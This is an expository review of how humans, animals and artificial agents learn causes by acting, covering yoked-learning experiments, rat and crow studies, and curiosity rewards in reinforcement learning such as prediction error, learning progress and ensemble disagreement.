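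In their third experiment, another 24 students watched 40 interventions on each circuit without choosing any themselves. For some circuits, the interventions came in a sensible order, beginning with each light by itself and moving on to the tests with one light covered. For others, the same 40 were shuffled. Students got all 12 answers right for 85% of the circuits in the ordered condition and 60% in the shuffled one. The ordered version may have been easier to remember, though students could take notes. For the two kinds of circuit in this experiment, people who watched an ordered sequence did at least as well as those who chose their own interventions in the first experiment. This comparison slightly favors the people who watched, because the researchers made sure the sequence included every necessary test. Even so, it suggests that much of the benefit of choosing comes from seeing events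 in an order that people can follow, which a good demonstrator can also provide.

### Someone else's good questions

A sequence of examples may make sense only to the person who chose it. *Category Learning Through Active Sampling* (Markant and Gureckis, 2010) tested 180 students on a task about television antennas. Each antenna was a circle with a line through it, and the circle's size, the line's angle, or both determined which of two channels it usually picked up. Some students designed antennas and found out which channel each one received. Others saw random antennas, and a yoked group saw antennas that another student had designed. All the students then sorted new antennas by channel.

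The most useful antennas to test are those near the boundary between the two channels, where the answer is least certain. Students who designed antennas closer to the boundary sorted new ones more accurately, but their yoked partners did not benefit from seeing those antennas. When only one feature mattered, yoked students who saw antennas closer to the boundary tended to do worse, although this trend fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). As a group, yoked students did no better than students who saw random antennas, and both groups did worse than the designers.

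*Is it better to select or to receive?* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) attributes this to people choosing examples that test their own current hypothesis. Suppose one student has worked out that size matters and that the boundary lies somewhere between 40 and 60 millimetres. She tests a 50-millimetre antenna, and either result rules out half of the range. Her partner still thinks the angle matters, so he learns little about his own hypothesis from the result. He has seen all the same examples, but he would need a perfect memory to apply them all to a new hypothesis.

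MacDonald and Frank replicated the basic result in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, which repeated the antenna task online and found a larger advantage for choosing than the 2014 study had (0.73 standard deviations instead of 0.47). Their yoked participants also did worse than the people whose antennas they saw. In a further experiment, people who saw random examples before designing their own antennas improved more and designed more useful ones than people who designed first, apparently because the examples gave them hypotheses worth testing.

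However, the task involves sorting things into categories, and the advantage of choosing may depend on people's first guesses. Most people start by looking for a rule that uses one feature, and a learner who never considers the right rule may keep choosing good tests of wrong ones. In the 2014 study, choosing brought no advantage when the true rule combined size and angle, though MacDonald and Frank did find an advantage.

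### Children who choose, obey or watch

The results from adults suggest that children should also learn more when they choose their own actions. *Children's use of interventions to learn causal structure* (McCormack, Bramley and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a box that had three rotating shapes on its lid. Spinning shape A always made B and C turn. A might drive each of them directly, or the motion might pass from A to B to C, or from A to C to B. Children aged five to eight could spin any shape and hold one still with a stop sign. One group chose what to do, another did the same actions on instruction, and a third watched the experimenter do them. The table shows how many of the 70 children in each group picked the right diagram out of three.

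| How the child took part | Correct when the motion passed along a chain | Correct when A drove both shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the actions | 55.7% | 75.7% |
| Followed instructions | 48.6% | 80.0% |
| Watched | 45.7% | 65.7% |

None of the differences between groups was significant. With groups of this size, a gap of less than about 17 percentage points would usually go undetected, so choosing may still make a difference. But an advantage as large as the one among Sobel and Kushnir's students would probably have shown up.

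Choosing seemed to change how the children learned. Among children who chose their own tests, those who ran more informative ones were more likely to identify the chain, but test quality made no difference for children who received the same tests from someone else. Sobel and Kushnir had found a similar pattern in adults. The pattern may mean that tests help most when they answer the learner's own question. It could also mean that bright children both choose good tests and interpret them well. Their partners, who were not necessarily as bright, would then show no link between test quality and success.

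The younger children also chose poorly. They liked to spin A, which made everything move but did not help them tell the three diagrams apart. This may be one reason why the children gained less than adults did from being free to choose.

### Giving oneself the credit

In 2009, however, Tamar Kushnir, Henry Wellman and Susan Gelman described a bias in preschoolers towards their own actions. The child controlled one possible cause of an effect and the experimenter controlled another. They first acted separately and then at the same time. If each action had worked only some of the time, children tended to credit themselves when the effect followed a joint attempt. They showed no such preference if each had worked every time.

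So children favour their own actions as causes when the evidence is unclear, but they don't assume that they make everything happen. There can be good reasons for favouring their own actions. A child knows what prompted her to press a button, but for all she knows, the experimenter pressed his because he had noticed something, or was also working a hidden switch. When both people act at once, though, the two causes are confounded.

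Adults also seem to treat their own choices as special. In the first two experiments of *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, Hagmayer and Sloman found that people based their choices on the causal structure behind a situation. For example, someone who thinks this way will not turn a barometer's needle to improve the weather.

But people do not always separate what they have done from what they have seen. In Lagnado and Sloman's rocket task, pressure was never high at low temperature unless a student had set it that way. When the students later estimated how likely high pressure was at low temperature, their answers matched how often they had seen the combination, including the times they had produced it themselves. They may have thought the question was about what they had seen, or they may have failed to discount their own interference.

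### A car that moves by itself

Young children learn readily from what other people do. Goddu and Gopnik report that 14-month-olds who saw an adult light up a box by touching it with her head did the same a week later. If the adult couldn't use her hands because she was wrapped in a blanket, infants used their own hands instead. They had apparently understood what she was trying to achieve, not just how she moved. Toddlers between 18 and 30 months can also learn quite abstract rules from demonstrations, such as that two identical objects will set off a blicket detector and two different ones will not.

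Events that involve no person give toddlers much more trouble. In an experiment that Andrew Meltzoff, Anna Waismeyer and Alison Gopnik published in 2012, children saw a toy car run into a block, after which an egg-shaped object lit up. When the car ran into a different block, nothing happened. For some children a person pushed the car, and for others it moved by itself. In both cases, two-year-olds looked towards the egg only when the car hit the correct block, so they had learned to predict the light. The experimenter then asked the children to make the egg light up. Two- and three-year-olds pushed the car into the correct block if they had seen a person push it, but not if they had seen it move by itself. Four-year-olds succeeded either way.

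The toddlers who failed had a predictive model of the car and the egg, but they did not use it as a causal one. Inattention can't explain their failure, since they looked to the egg at the right moments. They might have failed because nobody had shown them how to push the car, so they had no action to copy. A similar experiment, published by Elizabeth Bonawitz and her colleagues in 2010, makes this less likely. Goddu and Gopnik report that two- and three-year-olds also succeeded after seeing the car move by itself if the experimenter said that the car "makes it go". Nobody had shown these children how to push the car either.

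Goddu and Gopnik conclude that children under four closely associate causes with people's actions, and see most other events as sequences that they can predict but not control. The exceptions are events in which objects touch or that someone describes in causal language. A toddler's caution is partly reasonable, because when a car moves by itself, a hidden mechanism might be driving both the car and the light, as the clockwork drove the lever and the duck. A person's hand is more likely to be an outside influence. But caution doesn't explain why the toddlers didn't even try the car when asked to turn on the light, since they had nothing to lose by trying.

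By about the age of four, children can infer a cause from a regular pattern of events in which no one acts. This gives them many more events to learn from, but it can also lead to the mistakes that come with relying on observational data.

### Learning from people

These experiments support three explanations of why acting helps, each for a different comparison. First, acting can give the learner better data. Running rocket tests reveals things that watching untouched rockets cannot, but this advantage disappears when the watcher sees someone else's tests. Second, acting can produce data that fit the learner's current question. This best explains why yoked adults fall behind, but children's overall scores show little sign of it, and an orderly demonstration can make up for much of the disadvantage. Third, an action can mark an event as a cause. This explains the timing advantage and the toddlers'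 success with the hand-pushed car, even when someone else pushes it.

A child can therefore get interventional data without acting. A child who watches a parent flip switches, open jars and turn taps sees hundreds of interventions a day, many of them too skilful for her to perform herself. Other animals seem to make much less use of such evidence. Engineers have tried to give machines access to it by training them on recordings of people.

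Watching people can mislead a learner, because a person's action is not always an intervention in the strict sense. For example, people put up umbrellas when dark clouds gather, so a child who noticed the umbrellas but not the clouds might conclude that umbrellas cause rain.

Children also copy steps that do nothing. If an adult taps a clear box with a stick before opening it, many preschoolers will tap it too, even though they can see that the tap moves nothing inside. Derek Lyons and his colleagues reported in 2007 that children kept doing this after being told to leave out unnecessary steps. The researchers argued that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causes, a habit that usually helps them learn but misleads them here. Other psychologists think children copy to fit in, or because they see the tap as part of the proper way to open the box. If so, the children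 may hold no false belief about how the box works.

In either case, the demonstration confounds the tap with the opening, because the adult always does both. To find out whether the tap matters, a child has to open the box without tapping or see someone else do so.

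## What do other animals learn from manipulating objects?

A chimpanzee that rakes in a banana with a stick produces interventional data, and so does a crow that drops a stone down a tube. Researchers disagree about whether either animal learns anything causal from the result. This is hard to settle partly because whether animals represent causes at all is a separate question from whether their knowledge comes from play and handling. An animal could learn about causes by watching, or handle objects all day and form only habits.

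### "I cause", "they cause", "it causes"

Goddu and Gopnik call knowledge on their fruit-tree scale first-personal when the animal itself shakes the branch, third-personal when another animal does, and impersonal when the wind does. According to their figure, some animals have the first kind, only humans have the second, and only humans over the age of four have the third.

Causal knowledge also varies in generality, which Goddu and Gopnik treat as a separate dimension. An animal that tracks a moving object with its eyes has impersonal but very narrow knowledge. Trial-and-error learning can cover many objects and outcomes, but only outcomes of the learner's own actions.

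The claim about third-personal knowledge is hard to test, because an animal can benefit from watching without understanding what it saw. A chimpanzee that sees another drop a stone on a nut may become interested in the stone and then work out the rest by trial and error. Goddu and Gopnik accept that some primates imitate, and elsewhere in their review they grant third-personal knowledge to "some non-human animals". So their "only humans" is better read as a claim about degree. The claim about impersonal knowledge is more definite, and the best-known evidence against it comes from rats.

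### The tone the rat made itself

*Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues, 2006) argued that rats could work out what an action would lead to after learning only by observation. The paper's *Supporting Online Material* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) describes the procedure. Over six days, hungry rats sometimes saw a light and then heard a tone, sometimes saw the light and then got sugar water, and sometimes heard a noise as they got sugar water. Then a lever appeared in the cage. For some rats, each press produced the tone. For each of these rats, a yoked partner in the next cage heard the same tones, whatever the partner did.

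If the rats took the light to be a cause of both the tone and the sugar, their model had the same structure as the model of air pressure, the barometer and the storm. A tone that comes on by itself is then a sign of the light, and so of sugar, but a tone that the rat makes with the lever is a sign of neither, just as a barometer needle turned by hand is not a sign of a storm. The rat should therefore check the feeder less after making the tone itself. The noise, however, came with the sugar directly, so a rat that produced the noise should still expect sugar.

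The results fitted both predictions. In data from 23 rats, those that had produced the tone poked their noses into the feeder less than their partners did, and producing the noise made no significant difference. The contrast between the two sounds only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05).

A second experiment compared this arrangement with a chain, in which the tone came before the light and the light before the food. In a chain, a rat that produces the tone by pressing should still expect food. Between 10 and 20 seconds after the tone, pressing reduced feeder visits in the common-cause group but not in the chain group, as predicted. During the tone itself, the effect of pressing did not differ significantly between the groups. This fits the prediction poorly, because a rat with the common-cause model should expect the food at the same time as the tone. The predicted difference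 appeared in a period when only the chain group had learned to expect food.

A much simpler explanation is also possible: a rat that has just pressed a lever may keep pressing it, and it can't put its nose in the feeder while it does. Blaisdell and colleagues had considered this, and answered that rats that produced the noise visited the feeder often, and that rats that produced the tone made about as many presses in total as their partners. But the totals don't show how many presses occurred during the tone, and a programming error had erased the lever data from the second experiment.

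In *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009) repeated the main experiments and also recorded lever presses. Feeder visits were low where lever pressing was high. Dwyer and Burgess (2011) report in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?* that the repeat experiments also failed to replicate the result on which the causal interpretation depends, that pressing mattered only after common-cause training. They grant that competition between pressing the lever and visiting the feeder doesn't show that rats can't reason. A man turning on a sprinkler in front of his house can't also take in the washing at the back, but he may still know that it isn't raining. They prefer to explain the results by competition because it is simpler, following Morgan's Canon, a rule from 1894 against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain its behaviour. Another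 simple account, which other researchers have simulated, is that the lever press becomes a signal that no food is coming.

In 2008, Kenneth Leising led a further test by Blaisdell's group. Rats again expected less food after a tone they had made themselves, but not after a tone that followed an outside event. If the effect is causal, it may apply only to the rat's own actions, which are more likely than most events to be independent of everything else.

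Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, found that neither side's explanation matched what rats do from moment to moment. They replicated the basic effect with 20 rats and recorded their movements every tenth of a second. Rats that produced the tone visited the feeder less while it played but more in the ten seconds before they pressed the lever. During the tone they spent at least as much time at the far end of the cage as their yoked partners did, so the lever wasn't keeping them busy. They also hadn't lost interest in food, which the causal account implies they would. Bowers and Timberlake argue that a hungry rat treats a lever rather like a cricket, first searching, then nosing about, then grabbing and biting. A grab therefore comes just as nosing is giving way to other behaviour. The yoked rats' feeder visits dipped similarly around the times they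 touched the lever, although touching it produced no tone.

Bowers and Timberlake used only common-cause training, so their experiment can't show whether the dip depends on what the rats had learned about the light. They also point out that in the original training the light led to the tone or to food but never to both together, which is an odd way to teach that it causes both. The original experiment is clever, but its evidence that rats have causal models is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

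In *Associative foundation of causal learning in rats*, rats first learned that they could produce a harmless sound. The researchers then paired the sound with something unpleasant, and afterwards the rats avoided producing it, unless the unpleasant event had meanwhile stopped being unpleasant to them. So the rats had decided what to do by combining something they learned by acting with something they learned from events nobody appeared to control. The researchers conclude that associations between events can support this sort of intervention. The result is evidence against Goddu and Gopnik's scheme, but only if the rats took the sound to be a cause of the unpleasant event and not merely a warning of it.

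### Crows and the falling block

New Caledonian crows make hooked tools in the wild, so they seem good candidates for causal understanding. In *Of babies and birds*, Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014) gave them a clear plastic box with a platform inside. When a small block fell on the platform, it tipped and released food. At first the block sat on a ledge inside the box, with meat tied to the block. A crow that pulled at the meat accidentally knocked the block onto the platform and released the food. In other trials the block lay on the ground outside the box, and the crow had to pick it up and drop it through the right one of six holes.

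Five crows had 100 trials of each kind, and none ever put the block into the box. Three other crows learned to do it when the researchers rewarded every small step towards it, so the movement itself was not too hard. Of 22 two-year-old children who tried to win a marble from the same box, 16 succeeded, one of them before seeing the block fall. The other 15 needed about six trials on average. Most of the successful children never tried a wrong hole.

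In *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, Jacobs, von Bayern and colleagues (2015) called the conclusion premature on methodological and theoretical grounds. Taylor's team replied that there was still no conclusive evidence that crows or their relatives could create such interventions. The conditions seem to have favoured the children. An adult told them they were playing a game to get balls and encouraged them in every trial, while the crows had to discover for themselves that the block outside the box was useful. All five crows touched it early on, and three picked it up and dropped it, but they got no reward for this and left the block alone by the end. Five birds are also too few to show that the species can't create such interventions.

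Crows do better when their own bodies are part of the event. In 2009 Auguste von Bayern and her colleagues let crows push a platform down with their beaks to get food. When the researchers moved the platform out of reach at the bottom of a tube, the birds dropped stones on it. Taylor and colleagues suggest that crows can use what they learn from direct contact but not what they see one object do to another. If so, acting would be the only source of data a crow could use. But the two experiments used different apparatus and different birds, so the suggestion still needs a direct test.

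The crows' learning from the platform was also limited. Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, offered crows heavy objects that would work the platform and light ones that would not, and the birds showed no preference. They may have learned that an object has to touch the platform, but not that it has to hit hard enough. They may even have been trying to reach down the tube with the objects and then let go.

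Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, describes a similar limit in another task. Three of six crows learned to pull meat along a tube without losing it down a hole, and they transferred the skill to a quite different-looking table with a hole in it. They then failed with a tube that had two holes, only one of which had a base and could trap the meat. Taylor concludes that crows reason about visible features, such as holes and contact, and that there is no evidence yet that they reason about hidden mechanisms such as gravity.

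He also warns against treating such failures as final, since crows have repeatedly done better when researchers changed the task. They can, for instance, judge how heavy objects are by watching them move in a breeze. No agent moves the objects, so this resembles the case of the wind in the fruit tree, although a crow might only have learned that things that flutter feel light. *Of babies and birds* had noted that children, but not jays, could solve a water puzzle in which dropping a stone into one tube raises the water in another that seems unconnected. Within weeks, *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (Logan, Jelbert and colleagues, 2014) reported the first solution by a non-human animal.

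### Floppy sticks and hidden balls

Results with chimpanzees are equally mixed. Goddu and Gopnik describe experiments in which a person waved two sticks to show that one was rigid and the other floppy. Chimpanzees that needed a stick to pull in a reward did not reliably choose the rigid one, and often kept trying with the floppy one. Goddu and Gopnik take this to mean that the chimpanzees did not understand that rigidity mattered.

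Later work suggests otherwise. Héctor Marín Manrique, Alexandra Gross and Josep Call reported in 2010 that 21 great apes, nine of them chimpanzees, picked the one rigid tool out of three unfamiliar ones about nine times in ten, starting with the first trial. When a new task needed a flexible tool, they could choose that instead, which a simple learned preference for rigid tools would not explain.

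Hidden causes seem harder for animals to infer. Civelek, Call and Seed (2020), in *Inferring Unseen Causes*, dropped a ball into an opaque forked tube that led to two boxes. A metallic or wooden sound indicated which box held the ball. In one condition the sound came after the drop, as if the ball had made it on landing. In the other it came before the drop, so it was equally informative but could not have been caused by the fall. A learner that only associates sounds with boxes should do equally well in both conditions.

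Four-year-olds chose the correct box 62% of the time when the sound came second and 50% when it came first. Three-year-olds were at chance either way, and so were 11 zoo chimpanzees. Scores did not rise steadily with age. Five-year-olds scored 55% when the sound came second, and six-year-olds scored 60% with both orders, perhaps because they can treat any reliable sound as a clue. The chimpanzees also failed a simpler version in which the experimenter shook boxes, while three-year-olds did better with it if she used causal language.

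Civelek and colleagues leave open whether the chimpanzees failed to infer the hidden cause or just had trouble telling the sounds apart. In earlier experiments, apes used the rattle of a shaken cup to find food, but not when a person played a recording of the rattle over the cup. This suggests they thought the food caused the noise. Critics reply that a recording doesn't sound quite the same, and that the apes may have learned to look for shaking and rattling together.

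The most direct test of the scheme used a blicket detector. In 2016 Christoph Völter, Inés Sentís and Josep Call showed great apes which objects made a machine release food. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans then chose the right object and ignored one that had worked only together with another. They had learned this from a person's actions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only humans have third-personal causal knowledge. But when new evidence required them to revise their view of an earlier event, the apes succeeded only if they had operated the machine themselves, while three-year-old children could do it after watching.

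Even insects can learn from others in something like this way. Olli Loukola and his colleagues trained bumblebees to roll a ball to a target for sugar water, and reported in 2017 that bees learned better after seeing another bee move the ball than after seeing a hidden magnet move it. Many then used a nearer ball than the one they had seen moved, so they weren't copying exactly. The advantage of seeing an agent resembles the result with toddlers and the toy car, though bees may simply pay more attention to other bees. Goddu and Gopnik's order of difficulty, from learning by one's own actions to learning from events without an agent, therefore seems sounder than the boundaries they draw, because several species can learn from more than their own actions in some tasks.

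### What handling adds

None of this shows that animals need to handle objects to learn about them. To show this, researchers have to give some animals experience that others lack, and few have done so.

In 1945 the psychologist Herbert Birch gave six young chimpanzees a hoe-shaped stick and food they could reach only by pulling it in with the stick. Only two succeeded, and one of them already had a habit of playing with sticks. Birch then left sticks in their enclosure for three days. The chimpanzees waved them and poked things with them, and when he tested them again, all six got the food quickly. But Birch had no comparison group that waited three days without sticks, so the chimpanzees may have improved partly because they had already tried the task once.

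In 2017, Megan Lambert and her colleagues reported a better-controlled study of New Caledonian crows and kea, large and very playful parrots from New Zealand. The birds could explore sets of new objects, some of which would work as tools in a later task. Several birds of both species then chose working tools more often than chance. None did so in a control experiment where they could not explore the objects first. So the birds seem to have used what they learned from handling the objects to choose between them.

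The birds also explored the objects both before and after they had met the task. Birds looking for information about the objects should have examined them for longer or in a different way once they knew that some were useful, but neither species did. Unlike the preschoolers, who tested the snap-together beads mainly when they had something to find out, the kea and crows seem to have picked up useful facts while exploring much as they always did.

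*New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues, 2011) hints at how handling might help. Crows learned to drop stones into a tube of water to bring floating food within reach. Some discarded unsuitable objects before seeing their effect on the water, presumably because they could feel in the beak that the objects were too light. A bird that had only looked at the objects would have lacked that information.

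An animal can also learn about an object's properties by watching someone else handle it. Manrique, Gross and Call let apes bend tools themselves in one condition and watch a person bend them in another. The apes chose tools equally well in both conditions, and did worse only when the tools lay still and they could only look at them. To learn how rigid a tool was, the apes therefore needed someone to intervene on it, but they did not have to do so themselves.

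Bowers and Timberlake found a similar result in rats in *Intervening to learn about effects of one's actions* (2018). They tested whether a rat learns something different about a signal if it produces the signal with a lever instead of just receiving it. The usual measures of learning, such as visits to the feeder, showed no effect. Only the rats' general activity changed, which is difficult to interpret.

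### Players and tool users

Most of the other evidence about play comes from comparing species. In 2015 Alice Auersperg and her colleagues gave toys to three species of parrot and three of the crow family. New Caledonian crows and Goffin's cockatoos, the two best known for using tools, stood out for how they combined objects. Jacobs (2017) reports in *On the origins of physical cognition in corvids* that when New Caledonian crows hid objects, they mostly chose ones that resembled working tools.

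Such comparisons can't show that play leads to tool use. Species that find food in holes and under bark may have evolved both an urge to poke things into other things and the skill to use a stick, without one causing the other. Kea are also an exception, since they play with objects constantly but rarely use tools in the wild. Jacobs concludes that regular tool users do not necessarily do better than their relatives on tests of physical understanding.

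Macaques also make it hard to tell whether playing with objects leads to tool use. Some troops of Japanese macaques gather stones, rub them, clack them together and carry them about, though this gets them no food. Long-tailed macaques in Bali do the same, while members of their species on the coast of Thailand use stones to crack open shellfish. Stone play might be the beginnings of a skill that appears only where there is something to crack. But generations of monkeys have played with stones without developing such a skill, and researchers can't randomly assign wild troops to play or not.

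Researchers can study young crows more closely because they can control what the birds see. Bluff, Weir and colleagues (2007) report that tool-related behaviour emerges in young New Caledonian crows with no opportunity to learn from others. In the main experiment, Ben Kenward and his colleagues raised four chicks by hand and showed only two of them how to get food with a twig, but all four learned to do it. Before their twigs reached any food, the chicks made similar movements, such as rubbing sticks against their perches. Those first movements seem to be inherited, and practice presumably turns them into a skill. In the wild, young crows need about a year to become good at making tools from the stiff leaves of pandanus trees.

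The shapes of those leaf tools differ from place to place, so birds may also learn from each other. *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism* tests whether a crow could copy a tool from a memory of the finished product. Eight crows learned that a vending machine rewarded pieces of card of one size. When they later had only a large sheet and no example in view, they tore off pieces closer in size to the rewarded cards. In principle, a young crow could learn a local design from its parents' discarded tools, without watching its parents work. But these birds had put the cards into the machine and collected the rewards themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing a tool would be enough.

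Animals sometimes play with objects without learning anything that we know of. In 2022 Samadi Galpayage Dona, Lars Chittka and their colleagues described 45 bumblebees that could walk along a clear path to food or leave it to go among small wooden balls. The bees rolled the balls repeatedly, one of them 117 times, although they got nothing for it. In a further test, bees came to prefer the colour of a chamber where they had found balls, so the rolling seems to have been rewarding in itself. Younger bees rolled balls more than older ones, just as young mammals play more than adults. Rolling balls might help a bee develop the control it needs to handle flowers, but nobody has yet tested whether bees that had balls forage better than bees that had none.

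## How can a machine choose actions that teach it something?

Bumblebees that roll balls without getting any food seem to find the rolling itself rewarding. Engineers who want a machine to play have to write a formula for what counts as a reward. An artificial agent can then compute its own reward, called an intrinsic reward, for something like learning, without an outside task.

Suppose an agent with a world model presses the left lever of the two-lever box. The model predicts that nothing will happen, but the duck pops up. The agent compares the outcome with the prediction, adjusts the model so that it will predict the duck more strongly next time, and computes its intrinsic reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes the actions that earned the most reward more likely, and the agent chooses again. If there is also an outside task, the total reward at each step is

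r = r(outside) + β × r(intrinsic),

as Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write it, where β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. Without an outside task, the agent only explores, and what it learns depends heavily on the formula for the intrinsic reward.

### Rewarding mistakes

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its prediction errors. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, give the formula as

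r = ‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖,

where the bars stand for the size of the difference. A large error suggests that the model still has something to learn. Once it predicts the duck correctly, the left lever earns nothing more, and the agent does better to try the right one.

When the observations are camera images, much of the error may come from irrelevant details, such as leaves moving in the wind. Deepak Pathak and his colleagues addressed this problem in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). They trained a network to look at the images from before and after an action and work out what the action was. Leaves are no help with this, so the network should learn to describe an image by features, φ, that mostly concern things the agent can affect. The reward is the error in predicting those features:

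r = ‖predicted φ(next image) − φ(next image)‖².

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents with this kind of reward in 54 simulated environments. Agents that used Pathak's features outscored a random player in 75% of 48 Atari games, although their training ignored the score. In many games, losing sends the player back to the start, which the model already predicts well, so staying alive earns more intrinsic reward. When two such agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

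These results are partly due to how games are designed. Burda and colleagues suggest that people design games so that players who look for new things also make progress. In a few games without that property, the curious agents did worse than random ones.

### A television that shows static

A more serious problem arises when part of the environment is random. An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can keep earning rewards by watching static on an untuned television, because it can never learn to predict the static.

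The simplest such television has a single pixel that turns black (0) or white (1) at random, with equal chance. Next to it is a lamp that always comes on (1) when the agent presses a switch. The model starts by predicting 0.5 for both, so each squared error is 0.25. With practice, its prediction for the lamp rises to 1 and the error falls to 0. The best prediction for the pixel is still 0.5, so that error stays at 0.25. From then on, the agent gets a reward of 0.25 every time it looks at the television and none for pressing the switch.

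Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent received an outside reward for reaching the last room. Agents typically learned to get there every time when there was no television. Adding one made learning much slower, though some agents eventually succeeded. The researchers point out that a predictable environment can cause the same problem if the model is too simple to capture it.

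Pathak's features should ignore a television that runs by itself, because the static contains no information about what the agent did. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that they fail when the agent holds the remote control, because the agent's own action then triggers the random change.

### Rewarding progress

One solution is to reward the agent for getting better at predicting:

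r = earlier error − current error.

In 1991, Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding an agent for reducing its prediction error, an idea that Frédéric Kaplan and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer later developed as learning progress. Suppose a round of practice moves the prediction for the lamp from 0.5 to 0.6. The squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16, so the agent receives a reward of 0.09. For the pixel, the average error stays at 0.25, so the average reward is zero. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) made this the basis of a general theory of curiosity, which he applied to infants, scientists and comedians. The theory holds that data are interesting only while the learner is still finding better ways to predict or compress them.

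Progress is difficult to measure, though. The agent might compare its errors on a single observation just before and after training on it. If the pixel turns white and training moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.55, the error falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. The agent receives a reward of about 0.05, although its next prediction will be no better.

Bhaskara and Wang tested several rewards on a 30-by-30 grid. In one half of the grid, each square always showed the same pattern of 200 black and white pixels. In the other half, the pattern was random at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent's model predicted the learnable half. A model that had learned nothing and predicted 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07.

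| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Progress on a single observation | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Error above an estimated noise level | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for its errors learned almost nothing about the learnable half, because it spent its time on the static. The agent rewarded for progress on single observations did much better, but still worse than one that moved at random. Random movement works well here because the grid has no obstacles, so an agent soon wanders into the learnable half.

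The most successful practical reward was the current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain however long the agent trains. A second network learned this estimate, and for the random squares it came within 5% of the true value after 400 steps. The network learns quickly because it predicts only the size of the error, not all 200 pixels. But this was one small grid, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method on anything more complicated.

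Hou and colleagues also use a second network to estimate the model's average error before its latest update. The agent's reward is the difference between this average and the current error, so a single lucky picture affects the reward less. Even with a perfect measure of progress, an agent rewarded only for progress may give up too early on skills that show no improvement until after long practice.

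### Rewarding disagreement

Another solution is to train several models on the same data and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built an agent called Plan2Explore, whose reward is the variance of the predictions μ₁, …, μ_K of K models around their mean, μ̄:

r = Σ (μₖ − μ̄)² / (K − 1).

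Suppose five models start by predicting 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the random pixel. The variance is 0.1, so at first the agent gets some reward for watching the television. After the models have seen enough static, they all predict 0.5 and the variance falls to zero, although all five are still wrong every time. For the lamp, all five settle on 1, and the variance also falls to zero.

Sekar and colleagues show that this reward approximates the expected information gain about the model's parameters. Uncertainty about the next observation comes partly from not knowing the right model and partly from noise that no amount of data can remove. Disagreement roughly measures the first part. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) mentions an older method, VIME, that rewards information gain about the model directly, but such calculations require a lot of computation when the observations are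 images.

Disagreement also lets an agent plan ahead, because the agent can calculate it for places it has only imagined. It can calculate prediction error only after seeing the outcome, which by then is no longer new. Plan2Explore uses its world model to simulate where various actions would lead, then heads for places where it expects the models to disagree. In tests on 20 tasks with simulated bodies, it first explored without any reward, and the researchers then revealed the tasks, such as standing, walking or doing a flip. It performed almost as well as an agent that had received rewards for the task all along.

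Rewarding disagreement requires training several models, and the reward for observing static takes time to fade. Hou and colleagues compared this method with their progress reward on a simulated car in a valley. Without noise, the agent rewarded for disagreement reached 91% of the possible combinations of position and speed, and the agent rewarded for progress reached 77%. When the researchers added an action that produced a random observation, the figures fell to 61% and 67%. Noise reduced coverage less with the progress reward, but with only five runs each, the difference between 61% and 67% could easily be chance. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020) also found that a progress reward did better than disagreement, in a simulated room where the agent watched other agents move.

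Models can also agree and all be wrong. If all five are too simple to represent how the right lever works, they may all come to make the same wrong prediction, and the agent will have no reason to try that lever again.

### An agent that predicts its own mistakes

*Learning to Play with Intrinsically-Motivated Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes a different way to look ahead. The agent is a sphere with a camera in a simulated playroom, ten metres by ten, that contains one or two objects such as cones or cylinders. It can turn, move about, and push or twist any object in view and within two metres.

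The agent has two networks. The world model looks at images from before and after an action and tries to work out what the action was. The other network, which Haber and colleagues call the self-model, learns to predict how large the world model's errors will be over the next few steps if the agent takes a particular action. The agent then chooses among actions with probabilities that favour large errors:

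P(action) ∝ exp(c × total predicted error),

where c is a constant. The agent therefore seeks out whatever its world model is worst at.

At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and the world model's errors fell as it learned what the agent's own motion looked like. Then the errors rose again, because the agent had begun to approach objects and push them. By the end, the agent had an object in view and within reach in 61% of frames, compared with 0.4% when the researchers trained the same world model with random actions. With two objects in the room, the agent also learned to bring them together when its self-model predicted 40 steps ahead, but not when it predicted only five.

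The networks' accuracy improved less than the agent's behaviour changed. In tests with objects, the playful agent's world model correctly identified the force that had acted on an object 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the random agent's model. For twists, the figures were 43% and 41%. The researchers also used the networks' visual features to identify which of 16 shapes was in view. The playful agent's features were right 28.5% of the time and the random agent's 12.3%, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

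Another version of the agent shows that handling objects is not enough. With fixed, random visual features, it still had an object within reach in 48% of frames, but its world model identified forces correctly only 33% of the time. The normal model did better than that even after random actions.

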